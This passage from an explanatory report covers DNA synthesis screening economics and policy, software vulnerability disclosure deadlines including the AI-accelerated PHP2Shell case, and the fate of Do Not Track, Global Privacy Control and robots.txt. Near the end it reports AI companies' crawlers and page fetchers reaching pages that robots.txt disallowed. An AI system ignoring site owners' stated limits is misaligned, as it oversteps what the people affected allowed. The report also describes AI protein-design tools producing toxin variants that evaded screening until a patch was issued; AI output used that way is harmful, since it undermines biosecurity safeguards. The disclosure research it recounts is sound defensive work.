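The invented prices below show what happens as synthesis becomes cheaper and screening does not.

| Cost of making the DNA | Careful supplier's price | Rival's price | Rival's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $310 | $300 | 3% |
| $30 | $40 | $30 | 25% |
| $10 | $20 | $10 | 50% |

A customer might ignore a 3% price difference for faster delivery or better service, but a university laboratory on a tight budget would probably notice a 25% difference. When HHS asked for comments in 2020, respondents said that screening had in fact grown markedly as a share of total costs, because expert staff remained expensive while the price of synthesis kept falling.

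Companies that screen orders carefully get some benefit from it. The IGSC's latest protocol notes that a company may be liable if it sends a regulated sequence to someone who isn't authorised to have it, even though no law requires the company to screen. Screening also helps protect the industry's reputation, since every supplier would suffer if an attacker used commercially ordered DNA. But a company that didn't screen carefully would share that protection without paying for it.

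Some suppliers want a law requiring every supplier to screen orders, because it would remove the price advantage of those that don't. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that a mandate would reward companies that already meet the standard and shut the others out of the world's largest market. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening, as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed, though they had little to lose because the duty would fall on another industry.

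Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, see a danger in this enthusiasm because a demanding rule could protect large suppliers from small competitors as well as careless ones. Large suppliers can spread the cost of compliance over more orders.

### Free tools from nonprofits

Nonprofits have tried to reduce the cost of screening. SecureDNA, which began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, offers free, fully automated software designed to raise few false alarms. It compares orders with its database in encrypted form, so that customers don't have to reveal their designs and nobody can use the database as a catalogue of dangerous sequences.

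In 2020, the World Economic Forum and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, called for a common international tool for screening DNA orders. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), launched in 2024, now provides one for free, with source code anyone can inspect.

In the example above, suppose a free tool replaced the $2 software and flagged only one order in 200. Screening would then cost 80 cents per order, and the careless rival's advantage on DNA that costs $30 to make would fall from 25% to less than 3%. SecureDNA's own paper, *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, suggests that free screening could also persuade governments to regulate if they have held back for fear of disadvantaging their own companies. It also says that advances in protein design will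 gradually make screening less effective.

Suppliers pay for their own reviewers, and taxpayers paid for the HHS guidance and NIST's work. Charitable donors have paid for much of the free software. Donor funding keeps the tools independent of the companies that use them, but it also means part of the system depends on grants that donors may not renew.

### What the tests found

In 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt tested 38 suppliers with orders related to the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people and is now under strict legal control. Existing procedures should catch an open request for the virus, so the three designed their orders as a harder test. Epstein and colleagues report that 36 of the 38 companies were willing to provide the DNA. Twelve of the 38 belonged to the IGSC.

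The IGSC called the study misleading, saying that the suppliers knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. Suppliers have good reason to trust a well-known laboratory, but the number of accepted orders doesn't show how many companies recognised the DNA and trusted the buyer, and how many never noticed. The IGSC could also speak only for its members, about a third of the companies tested.

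Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies at around the same time and found that the companies treated every order as suspect until it had passed the checks. Some companies' checks were more sensitive than others', which Kane and Parker attributed to a lack of standardised oversight.

Microsoft researchers separately tested the screening software. While preparing for a biosecurity meeting in 2023, they realised that AI tools for designing proteins might produce versions of dangerous proteins that it would miss. They ran the experiment entirely by computer simulation, as Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* explains, and found that most of the redesigned toxins might get through.

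The researchers then followed a practice from computer security by telling the IGSC and biosecurity experts in federal agencies about the weakness before making it public, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Horvitz notes in *The Paraphrase Project* that four commercial DNA suppliers helped test and repair the software. After ten months of private work, the team sent a patch to suppliers worldwide, and it published the study in *Science* in October 2025.

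In a second round, the repaired software flagged 97% of the malicious sequences. This was a large improvement, though nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many of the missed designs would have been harmful. The result also applies only to suppliers that install the update. Even so, the researchers, the suppliers and the government cooperated on the repair, though no law required it. The suppliers had little reason to resist, because the patch cost them far less than a scandal would.

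Neither test can produce a compliance rate for the industry, partly because there are no agreed right answers. A designer can calculate whether grey text passes the contrast rule, but a supplier has no official set of test orders with correct responses. An IGSC working group set out to create one, and *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes how unclear definitions of risk made this difficult. The group became a separate consortium in 2024. By June 2026 it had published a plan for agreeing on which sequences are dangerous, but no test set.

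Public exposure is also harder to use here than against inaccessible websites, because naming a careless supplier could send it dangerous customers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund. The fund wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants public policies and disclosures to leave a malicious buyer unsure which suppliers are lax. An outside body could still test suppliers and give the results privately to a regulator, but until recently no American regulator had the job of receiving them.

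### From self-certification to verified screening

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI finally tied screening to research money. The resulting framework, summarised in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed it. This went further than the NIH's laboratory rules because it used grant holders' purchases to put pressure on companies that received no grants.

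Suppliers responded to the White House's screening framework before anyone could check whether they complied. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* notes that federally funded customers must buy from compliant companies and declares, in a single sentence, that the firm complies. A statement like this was enough to qualify a supplier. The government had assigned agencies to develop ways of testing suppliers, but the agencies had not finished when President Trump revoked Biden's order behind the framework in January 2025.

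The framework's requirements were due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, in an order on biological research, Trump told agencies to revise or replace them within 90 days. No replacement appeared for a year and a half, and Epstein and colleagues heard from academic researchers who no longer knew which rules applied.

The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, the policy replaces self-certification with verification. NIST will set the standards and verify the screening services that suppliers use, and HHS will keep a public list of approved suppliers. To get on the list, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers itself. Benchtop machines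 will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised.

Here too, buyers face the funding ban of up to five years in Trump's order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives a university's purchasing office a strong reason to block unapproved suppliers, and suppliers that want university customers a strong reason to get approved.

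The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and NIST's part depends on its budget. The policy also doesn't cover DNA that companies and individuals buy with private money. Suppliers with both publicly funded and private customers may well screen every order, since running two systems would be awkward, but those with only private customers have no such incentive. A later president could also rewrite the policy, as Trump did with Biden's.

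In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require every company selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States to screen orders and verify customers. The House also has a bipartisan bill. Neither had passed by mid-November, and both will lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Industry support for such rules has depended on the details before. In 2021 a Maryland bill would have required suppliers to obtain state certification, with fines of up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade group, opposed it, arguing that screening needed a federal rule, and the bill's sponsors withdrew it.

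Britain published screening guidance for suppliers, customers and equipment manufacturers in October 2024, but compliance is voluntary. The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would go furthest. It would require every business that sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, whoever the customer is. Businesses would face audits by national authorities and fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the Act to be adopted in 2027.

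China has no national screening rule, yet BGI and Tsingke, two of its major suppliers, have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and declared that they screen. American buyers make roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so a foreign supplier that ignores American conditions risks losing a large part of its market.

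## How did security researchers get vendors to fix flaws by a deadline?

When Microsoft's researchers found the flaw in DNA-screening software, they told the suppliers before publishing. Most people who find security flaws now do the same, but researchers and software companies argued for years before this became normal. The finder usually can't fix a flaw, because only the vendor can change the program and send customers an update. But the finder controls when everyone else learns about the flaw, and researchers used that control to set deadlines for vendors to fix flaws.

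### From full disclosure to 45 days

In the early 1990s, a careful researcher who found a security flaw reported it to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The US Defense Department had set it up in 1988, after a self-copying program crippled thousands of computers. CERT/CC passed reports to vendors and generally published nothing until a fix existed. Vendors often took many months and ignored some reports. Repairs took engineers away from products the company could sell, and customers could not complain about flaws they did not know about.

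Some researchers responded by publishing everything they found, often with working attack code, on Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993. This practice, known as "full disclosure", got vendors' attention, but criminals read the list too, and customers had no patch. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called it "information anarchy" in 2001.

By then two compromises were available, both from parties that did not compete with the vendors. In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, a short text that anyone who found a flaw could attach to a report. It gave the vendor five working days to reply, after which a silent vendor could expect the finder to publish the flaw on Bugtraq. A vendor that replied and kept the finder informed could negotiate the publication date. That October CERT/CC announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after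 the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases.

International standards for vendors came more than a decade later. ISO/IEC 30111 (2013) covers how a company investigates and repairs a flaw, and ISO/IEC 29147 (2014) covers how it receives reports and warns users. Katie Moussouris, then at Microsoft, helped edit both. Neither standard limits how many days a repair may take, so finders had to set their own deadlines.

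### Google's 90 days

Google founded Project Zero in 2014 to look for serious flaws in widely used software, including its own. For over a decade before that, its researchers had let vendors decide when to fix flaws. Project Zero (2019) reports that many flaws took more than six months to fix and some were never fixed. The team gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, then published the technical details.

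Microsoft soon missed a deadline. It had scheduled a fix for 13 January 2015 and asked Google to wait, but Google published the flaw two days earlier. Microsoft complained that the decision felt like a "gotcha". The next month Project Zero added a 14-day grace period for vendors that commit to releasing a fix within that time.

In 2021 Project Zero also began to give users time to install patches. If the vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero now keeps the details private for 30 days after the patch (Willis, 2021). Under its *90+30 policy*, for example, if a vendor releases a patch on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details on day 77. If the vendor has no patch by day 90 and has not promised one within the grace period, Project Zero publishes the details that day. Vendors get seven days instead of 90 to fix flaws that attackers are already using.

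Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced the vendor, product and deadline for each flaw within about a week of reporting it. Willis (2025) explains that this should help companies that build on other companies' components. For example, a chipmaker may fix its driver promptly, but phone owners stay exposed until the phone's manufacturer includes the fix in an update.

The norm of setting disclosure deadlines has non-commercial origins, but its best-known enforcer, Project Zero, is part of Google and has a rich company's budget. Google competes with Apple in phones and with Microsoft in office software and cloud services, so it gains when customers lose confidence in those companies' products.

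Project Zero's record gives some reassurance that it does not favor Google. The team says it follows the same procedure with Google's products as an outside researcher would, and that other Google staff normally get no early access to its reports. On 3 November 2026, its public list of reports, *Reporting Transparency*, showed six from this year as overdue. Five of them concerned Google's Android software or Pixel phones, and the oldest had been open since March.

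The exceptions are harder to judge. By the time of the policy's last update, Google had extended the deadline in ten of 2,103 cases. Four of the ten were flaws in Samsung modem chips, which Google's Pixel phones also used. Project Zero said it extended the deadline for these because an attacker could have used them to take over a phone with little more than its number. That risk would justify a delay for any manufacturer, but Google had a stake in the decision, and no outside body could review it.

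### Why a vendor meets the date

No law obliges a vendor to meet a researcher's deadline. The vendor has a reason to do so if a repair costs less than it expects to lose by waiting. Let *C* be the cost of patching in time and *p* the chance that the finder really publishes. Let *D* be the vendor's expected loss if the details become public before it has a patch, and *S* its expected loss if they stay secret. *S* is more than zero because attackers may find the flaw on their own. The vendor patches if

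*C* < *pD* + (1 − *p*)*S*

Suppose a patch costs $200,000, and an attack would cost the vendor $2 million in lost business. The chance of an attack is 5% while the flaw is secret, so *S* is $100,000. Publication raises the chance to 20%, for an expected loss of $400,000, and bad publicity costs the vendor $100,000 more, so *D* is $500,000.

If the vendor is sure the finder will keep quiet, it expects to lose $100,000 by waiting. That is less than the patch costs, so it waits. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of publication, the expected loss rises to $140,000 and it still waits. Above 25%, patching is cheaper. But if the patch would cost $600,000, the vendor will miss the deadline even if publication is certain.

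The vendor's belief about *p* therefore matters a great deal, but a finder will be tempted to weaken it by waiting. Once a deadline has passed, publishing does little for the product's users, who would be safer if the finder held off until the patch was ready. The benefit comes later, when other vendors see that the deadline was real. If a finder always waits, vendors will soon stop taking the deadlines seriously, which is why Project Zero insists on consistency and grants so few exceptions.

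Customers bear part of the risk. Suppose each attack costs them $10 million, and vendors would leave 100 flaws open without a deadline. If each flaw has a 5% chance of being attacked, customers expect to lose $50 million. Now suppose a deadline gets 95 of the flaws fixed and the finder publishes the other five, each of which then has a 20% chance of being attacked. The expected loss falls to $10 million. Customers as a whole gain as long as vendors fix more than 75 of the 100 flaws. But customers of the five slow vendors are worse off, since their expected loss rises from $500,000 to $2 million per flaw, and they had no say in the decision to publish.

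Economists have studied how long the deadline should be. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a planner who sets how long the vendor has before the flaw is published, with the aim of reducing total harm to society. The deadline affects both how quickly the vendor delivers a patch and how good the patch is, so the shortest deadline is not necessarily the best.

### Evidence that vendors respond

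The best statistical study predates Project Zero. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. The flaws date from 2001 to 2003, according to Shape of Code (2016), a blog that reanalysed the data. Arora and colleagues estimated that publishing a flaw made a vendor that had not yet patched it nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

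For example, if a vendor has a 4% chance of releasing a patch in any week, the average wait is 25 weeks. Multiplying that chance by 2.5 raises it to 10% and shortens the average wait to ten weeks.

Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not published. This fits the idea that vendors fear publicity from a source their customers trust, though CERT/CC may have picked the flaws that mattered most. Finders don't choose at random what to publish either. The raw figures will understate the effect of publication if finders mostly publish when a vendor is slow, and overstate it if they publish when a flaw is easy to repair. The study also measured the effect of publication, whereas a deadline is meant to work before a flaw is published.

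Project Zero's own figures come closer to measuring the effect of the threat. Between February 2015 and July 2025, its deadlines applied to 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, and the team published 60 without a patch. Project Zero counts fixes in the grace period as meeting the deadline, which gives a rate of 96.9%. The rate for fixes within 90 days is 84.5%.

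Vendors also became faster. Schoen (2022) found that they took an average of 67 days to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported in 2019, and 52 days for those reported in 2021. Speed varied widely between vendors. From 2019 to 2021, Linux developers took 25 days on average and Microsoft took 83, partly because Microsoft releases most of its patches once a month. Oracle missed both the deadline and the grace period for four of its seven flaws.

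Some early figures made vendors look faster than they were. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 95% of recent flaws within 90 days, but the figure covered only flaws reported after 1 October 2014 and already fixed by mid-February 2015. It therefore left out any flaw that took five months to fix.

Even the better figures can't isolate the effect of deadlines, because nobody randomly assigned them to some reports and not others, and vendors were improving their security for other reasons too. Schoen cautions that Project Zero's reports may get unusually quick attention because vendors trust their quality and know that publication will follow. A student who reports a flaw in an obscure program probably waits longer for a fix.

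### What vendors say against deadlines

Vendors mainly object that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Project Zero replies that its reports usually describe only one of several flaws an attacker would need, and that turning a report into a reliable attack takes skill and money. Attackers with both could generally find another way in. That was a reasonable answer when the team first gave it, but it depends on attacks being expensive to build, and AI is making them cheaper.

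Vendors also object that one deadline cannot suit every product. A website's owner can repair it in an afternoon, while fixing a flaw in a processor may require new software from dozens of companies. Project Zero has partly accepted this objection, giving chipmakers and their partners 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of most modern processors. It still applies the 90-day deadline to hardware by default because, it says, the deadline had led vendors to invest more in hardware security.

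Deadlines may also lead a vendor to rush out a bad patch or neglect something more important. Project Zero offers to check patches and sometimes writes them. It has no complete answer to the problem of neglect, and concedes that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without deadlines. It proposes that more researchers set deadlines. But if every report has one, vendors can no longer use deadlines to judge which flaw is most dangerous, and a small team may be unable to meet them all.

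### Rewards, legal protection and law

A vendor can also prevent publication by threatening the person who found the flaw with legal action. In 2005 the network equipment maker Cisco went to court to stop Michael Lynn, a researcher, from repeating a talk on how to attack its routers. America's 1986 anti-hacking law forbids unauthorised access to computers, in terms broad enough to worry people who test other companies' systems. In the model, a credible lawsuit lowers *p*, which gives the vendor less reason to patch.

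Companies gradually moved from threatening researchers to rewarding them. In 1995 Netscape, an early browser maker, offered money for reports of flaws, a practice later called a bug bounty. Google started paying for flaws in its web services in 2010, and Microsoft started its own programmes in 2013. Bounties attract reports that finders might otherwise sell to criminals or spy agencies. But they can also weaken deadlines, because many programmes pay only if the finder stays silent until the company agrees to publication.

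Many of these programmes now include a safe harbour, a promise that the company will not take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules. Dropbox published one in 2018 and invited other companies to copy the wording. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the anti-hacking law. Researchers are now safer from legal action, but companies that have made no promise can still sue, and a later administration could withdraw the department's policy.

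The US government also applied the norm to itself. In September 2020 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, directed civilian federal agencies to publish a policy for receiving reports of flaws within 180 days. Agencies had to promise not to recommend legal action against good-faith finders. They could ask finders to delay publication for a reasonable, limited time, but not to stay silent permanently. That December President Trump signed a law on internet-connected devices bought by the government. The law required officials to align their disclosure guidelines with ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111 as far as practicable, so voluntary standards gained some legal weight through government purchasing, as WCAG had.

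The European Union has gone furthest. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and repair flaws "without delay".

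While the Act was in draft, security experts objected that governments would collect details of unrepaired flaws, which spies could use or thieves could steal. Legislators responded by letting authorities withhold sensitive reports from one another for security reasons. The Act sets strict time limits for telling the authorities about a flaw but no fixed number of days for repairing it, so researchers' deadlines still have a purpose.

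### The catalogue everyone shares

Since 1999 the CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) has given each publicly known flaw a number, which vendors, researchers and security software all use to identify it. It added more than 40,000 entries in 2024. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the programme under a contract with the US government.

In a letter leaked on 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE programme, which catalogues software flaws, would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment, and later said the problem had been administrative, not a lack of money. Members of the CVE board announced a separate foundation to make the programme less dependent on one government, and the EU opened its own database of flaws in May.

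If the contract had lapsed, anyone could still have reported a flaw to a vendor. But a hospital that runs thousands of programs uses CVE numbers to work out which patches it lacks, and without a common list its staff would have had to match competing names by hand. Voluntary norms can still depend on routine shared services that a single funder pays for, and most CVE users noticed this only a day before the contract was due to expire.

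### PHP2Shell and the strain from AI

In October 2026 the process nearly failed for PHP, a programming language that runs around 70% of websites. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer working on the results of a 2024 audit had noticed two years earlier that PHP could corrupt its memory when it ran out of space. Nobody could show how an attacker would use this. Every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the volunteer-based security team decided by consensus, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, called the delay "a structural failure".

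OpenAI then admitted PHP to Patch the Planet, a programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to take over a server through the memory problem. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and Wiz, another security firm, found another route on 24 August. The Foundation made the repair its top priority. In terms of the model, the working attack raised the expected harm from waiting far above the trouble of even an awkward patch. The developers cared about that harm because it would fall on their users, although they had no sales to lose.

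The developers planned to release the fix on 22 October, 72 days after Calif's report and well within Project Zero's 90-day deadline. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that the companies kept the flaws secret because current AI models can build attacks so quickly. On 20 October, the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online. Clint Gibler, who leads OpenAI's cyber research, wrote that "people everywhere began their own vuln hunting". The developers moved the release forward by a day, to 21 October.

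TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes further leaks. Calif accidentally published a video of the attack. Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patch early so that its customers could update promptly, released it more than six hours before everyone else, which gave attackers a chance to study the repair. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up, while Arghire (2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.

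Britain shut down more than 30 government services as a precaution, and Greig (2026) counted in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* hundreds of websites that went offline on 21 October. Whittaker (2026) reported in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the feared wave of break-ins was largely averted. By December, Irei (2026) had asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The outcome can't settle that question, because the shutdowns and hurried patching may have prevented the attacks.

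In this case, three teams found the same underlying problem within two weeks, so a finder can no longer assume that a flaw will stay secret for 90 days. That is a reason to shorten the deadline. But AI also produces more reports than maintainers can easily handle. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. A person still makes every decision and works on every patch, so a shorter deadline could lead to worse patches.

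AI also changes the balance of risk for customers. In the earlier example, they gained from deadlines if vendors fixed more than 75 flaws in 100. If AI raised the chance of attack after publication from 20% to 80%, and changed nothing else, vendors would have to fix about 94. But AI also helps attackers find unpublished flaws. If it raised the chance of attack on those flaws from 5% to 20% as well, the threshold would return to 75. Nobody has good figures for either change.

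Announcing early that a flaw exists looks riskier than it used to, because a person with a capable model now needs fewer hints to find it. In 2025, Willis described Project Zero's weekly notices as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", since they name only the vendor, the product and the dates. But in PHP's case, word that a serious flaw existed was enough to start a worldwide search for it. Project Zero's notices are less tempting to attackers because they do not say how serious a flaw is.

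The PHP security team has begun to change its procedures so that a majority can settle disputes over a fix. Project Zero still gives vendors its usual 90 days. On 30 October 2026, nine days after the PHP release, it reported nine flaws to Apple and gave the company until 28 January to fix them.

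## Which norms set by non-competitors did companies ignore?

Accessibility guidelines, the GPL, the biosafety rules and disclosure deadlines are well known largely because many companies came to comply with them. Studying such successes can show that a condition isn't always necessary. The GPL, for instance, bound companies without new legislation. But explaining why these norms succeeded requires comparing them with norms that failed. Even if every successful norm had a free and carefully written text, that would explain their success only if failed norms tended to lack one.

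The W3C also produced a well-known failure, Do Not Track, a browser signal that let users ask websites not to track them. It went through the same consensus process as WCAG, and large technology companies again sat on the committee, but most of the companies that received the signal ignored it. A second norm, robots.txt, worked for decades until some AI companies stopped obeying it. These two well-known failures are not a fair sample either, since most failed norms probably disappear before anyone studies them.

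### A signal without a meaning

When someone opens a web page, the browser sends requests to the site and usually to advertising companies whose code is on the page. An advertising company with code on a newspaper, a shoe shop and a medical site can combine a person's visits to all three into one profile. Do Not Track added a line to each request, "DNT: 1", meaning the user preferred not to be tracked. "DNT: 0" meant the user allowed tracking, and no line meant the user had expressed no preference.

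Browser makers adopted the signal quickly. Mozilla added it to Firefox in early 2011, and Microsoft's and Apple's browsers followed that March and April, according to LWN, a technology news site. Google added it to Chrome in November 2012. Adding the signal took browser makers little effort, but it protected users only if the companies that received it changed what they did. In September 2011, the W3C formed a group to work out what those companies should change.

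Its members disagreed over what "tracking" meant. Advertisers were willing to stop choosing adverts based on browsing history, but wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as market research. Privacy groups wanted to limit the collection too. The final text, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), defines tracking as collecting data about a person's activity "across multiple distinct contexts" and using it outside the context it came from. A context is a set of sites or services under the same control. A newspaper could therefore record what people read on its own site, but an advertising company could not follow them from there to a shop's site. Google could still combine someone's activity on its search engine and on YouTube, because it owns both.

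Microsoft made agreement on Do Not Track harder in May 2012 by announcing that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade groups, had promised at the White House that February to honour the setting if users chose it. After Microsoft's announcement, it told members they could ignore Internet Explorer's signal, since nobody could tell which users had chosen it. The W3C's final text supports the advertisers on this point, because it requires general-purpose browsers to leave the signal off until the user decides. Microsoft's defenders could reply that few people change defaults, so a signal that is off by default protects few of them. Microsoft stopped sending the signal by default in 2015.

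In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected the advertisers' proposal for the compliance rules. The Alliance left in September, shortly after Peter Swire, one of the chairs, had left. The W3C promised to continue "with renewed momentum", but Swire and others doubted it would succeed, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*. The group then polled its members on whether to stop, and Microsoft argued for continuing.

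The group eventually split the work into two documents. Fielding and Singer's text defines the signal but sets no requirements for honouring it, beyond how a company should announce its compliance. The second, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), describes practices that a company "may claim" to follow. A few companies, including Twitter and Pinterest, had promised to honour the signal, but Cookie Law's *The End of Do Not Track* points out that without a standard, each decided for itself what to stop doing.

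W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) records that all major browsers offered the Do Not Track setting by 2018. The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because, according to its announcement, "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia, 2019). Apple removed the setting from Safari the next month. By then the signal could even harm privacy, because a website can combine unusual browser settings to recognise a visitor.

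Honouring Do Not Track would have cost advertising companies money, so it required a real change. But it failed the other two tests of a binding norm. Outsiders could sometimes see that a page still contacted an advertising company, but not what the company did with the data. Companies also faced no penalty for ignoring the signal. A 2013 California law required websites to disclose how they responded to it, but a company could comply by stating that it did not respond. Promising to honour the signal was legally riskier, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break public promises.

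### The same idea with a law behind it

In 2020 a group of researchers, publishers and browser makers launched Global Privacy Control, which also adds one line to each request. The line means that the user does not want the recipient to sell or share their personal data. California's privacy law gives residents the right to refuse such sales, and the state's regulations require businesses covered by the law to treat the signal as a valid refusal.

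The first penalty came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. According to Lowenstein Sandler (2026), a law firm, Sephora had failed to process refusals sent through Global Privacy Control and did not fix this within the 30 days it was given. The state also alleged that giving customers' data to other companies for analytics and advertising could count as a "sale". Sephora therefore faced a legal definition of the kind that the W3C's members had failed for years to agree on.

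In September 2025, California, Colorado and Connecticut contacted businesses that appeared to ignore the signal and told them to comply immediately. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said, "Businesses have an obligation to honor this request." The same month, California's privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for ignoring such signals.

In February 2026 Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million, then the largest settlement under the law. According to Mondaq, it had honoured the signal only on the device that sent it, even when the customer was logged in to an account used on several devices. Someone who opted out on a laptop could still have their data sold when they watched Disney's programmes on a television. Lowenstein Sandler finds that the early cases among the Attorney General's seven settlements to that date were mostly about whether a company offered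 a way to opt out, while the later ones were about whether the opt-out worked throughout its systems.

Global Privacy Control passes all three tests for the businesses the law covers. Honouring it costs them revenue from data. An investigator can switch it on and see which advertising companies a page still contacts, though some breaches, like Disney's, take more work to find. A breach can lead to a penalty and a settlement that requires changes. The sums are small for a company like Disney, and there are too few settlements to tell how many businesses comply. From January 2027, another California law will require browsers to offer such a setting, so many more people may send the signal.

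### Why search engines obeyed robots.txt

In 1994 Martijn Koster, a Dutch software developer, proposed a way for websites to guide crawlers, the programs that visit pages automatically and copy them. The site's owner puts a text file called robots.txt at a standard place on the site, and a well-behaved crawler reads it before requesting anything else. A newspaper might write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
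Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /subscribers/
```

The first two lines mean that GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, should stay away from the whole site. The other lines let Google's search crawler visit everything except the subscribers' section. Nothing in the file stops a crawler that doesn't read it. About three quarters of the most popular sites publish a robots.txt file, according to Zyte's *75% of the web uses robots.txt*, though few of them name individual crawlers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer-based body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, made the format an official specification in 2022.

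Search companies had good reasons to obey robots.txt. They needed access to websites, and website owners wanted the visitors that search results sent. Search engines lost almost nothing by skipping a few private or useless pages. Obedience also helped in court. When an author sued Google in 2004 for showing stored copies of his pages, Google won partly because he had chosen not to use a well-known instruction that would have prevented it. For search engines, robots.txt therefore fails the first test of binding, since most of what it required suited them anyway.

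AI companies gain less from obeying. A crawler that collects training data takes articles without sending readers back to the publisher, and the resulting model may answer questions that people once visited the publisher's site to answer. Even AI summaries that link to their sources send few visitors. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts a Pew Research Center study of Americans' Google searches in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% for pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with one. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference.

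Publishers responded by restricting AI crawlers in their robots.txt files. Between April 2023 and April 2024, these restrictions spread from almost none of the text in several large training collections to more than 5% of it, and to over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. In November 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* joined the publishers that disallow bots by default. Individual artists have found it harder to restrict crawlers. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu and Savage, 2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many did not know about the file or could not edit it on the sites that host their work.

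### How often AI crawlers comply

Most AI companies' crawlers obeyed robots.txt in Liu and Savage's tests, but some did not. More recent figures come largely from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge or block bots and so profits when they worry about disobedience. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26% of AI bot requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times an earlier rate of 3.3%. The rate for the last quarter of that year is uncertain, because Digiday reported a TollBit figure of 30% while *Wired* reported 13%.

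Page fetchers load a page because someone has just asked a chatbot a question. In TollBit's figures for the first half of 2026, about 15% of the fetchers identified in Europe reached pages that sites had disallowed, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). OpenAI's fetcher reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it. Comparing the 15% with the earlier figures does not show whether compliance improved, because the 15% is a share of fetchers and the earlier figures are shares of requests.

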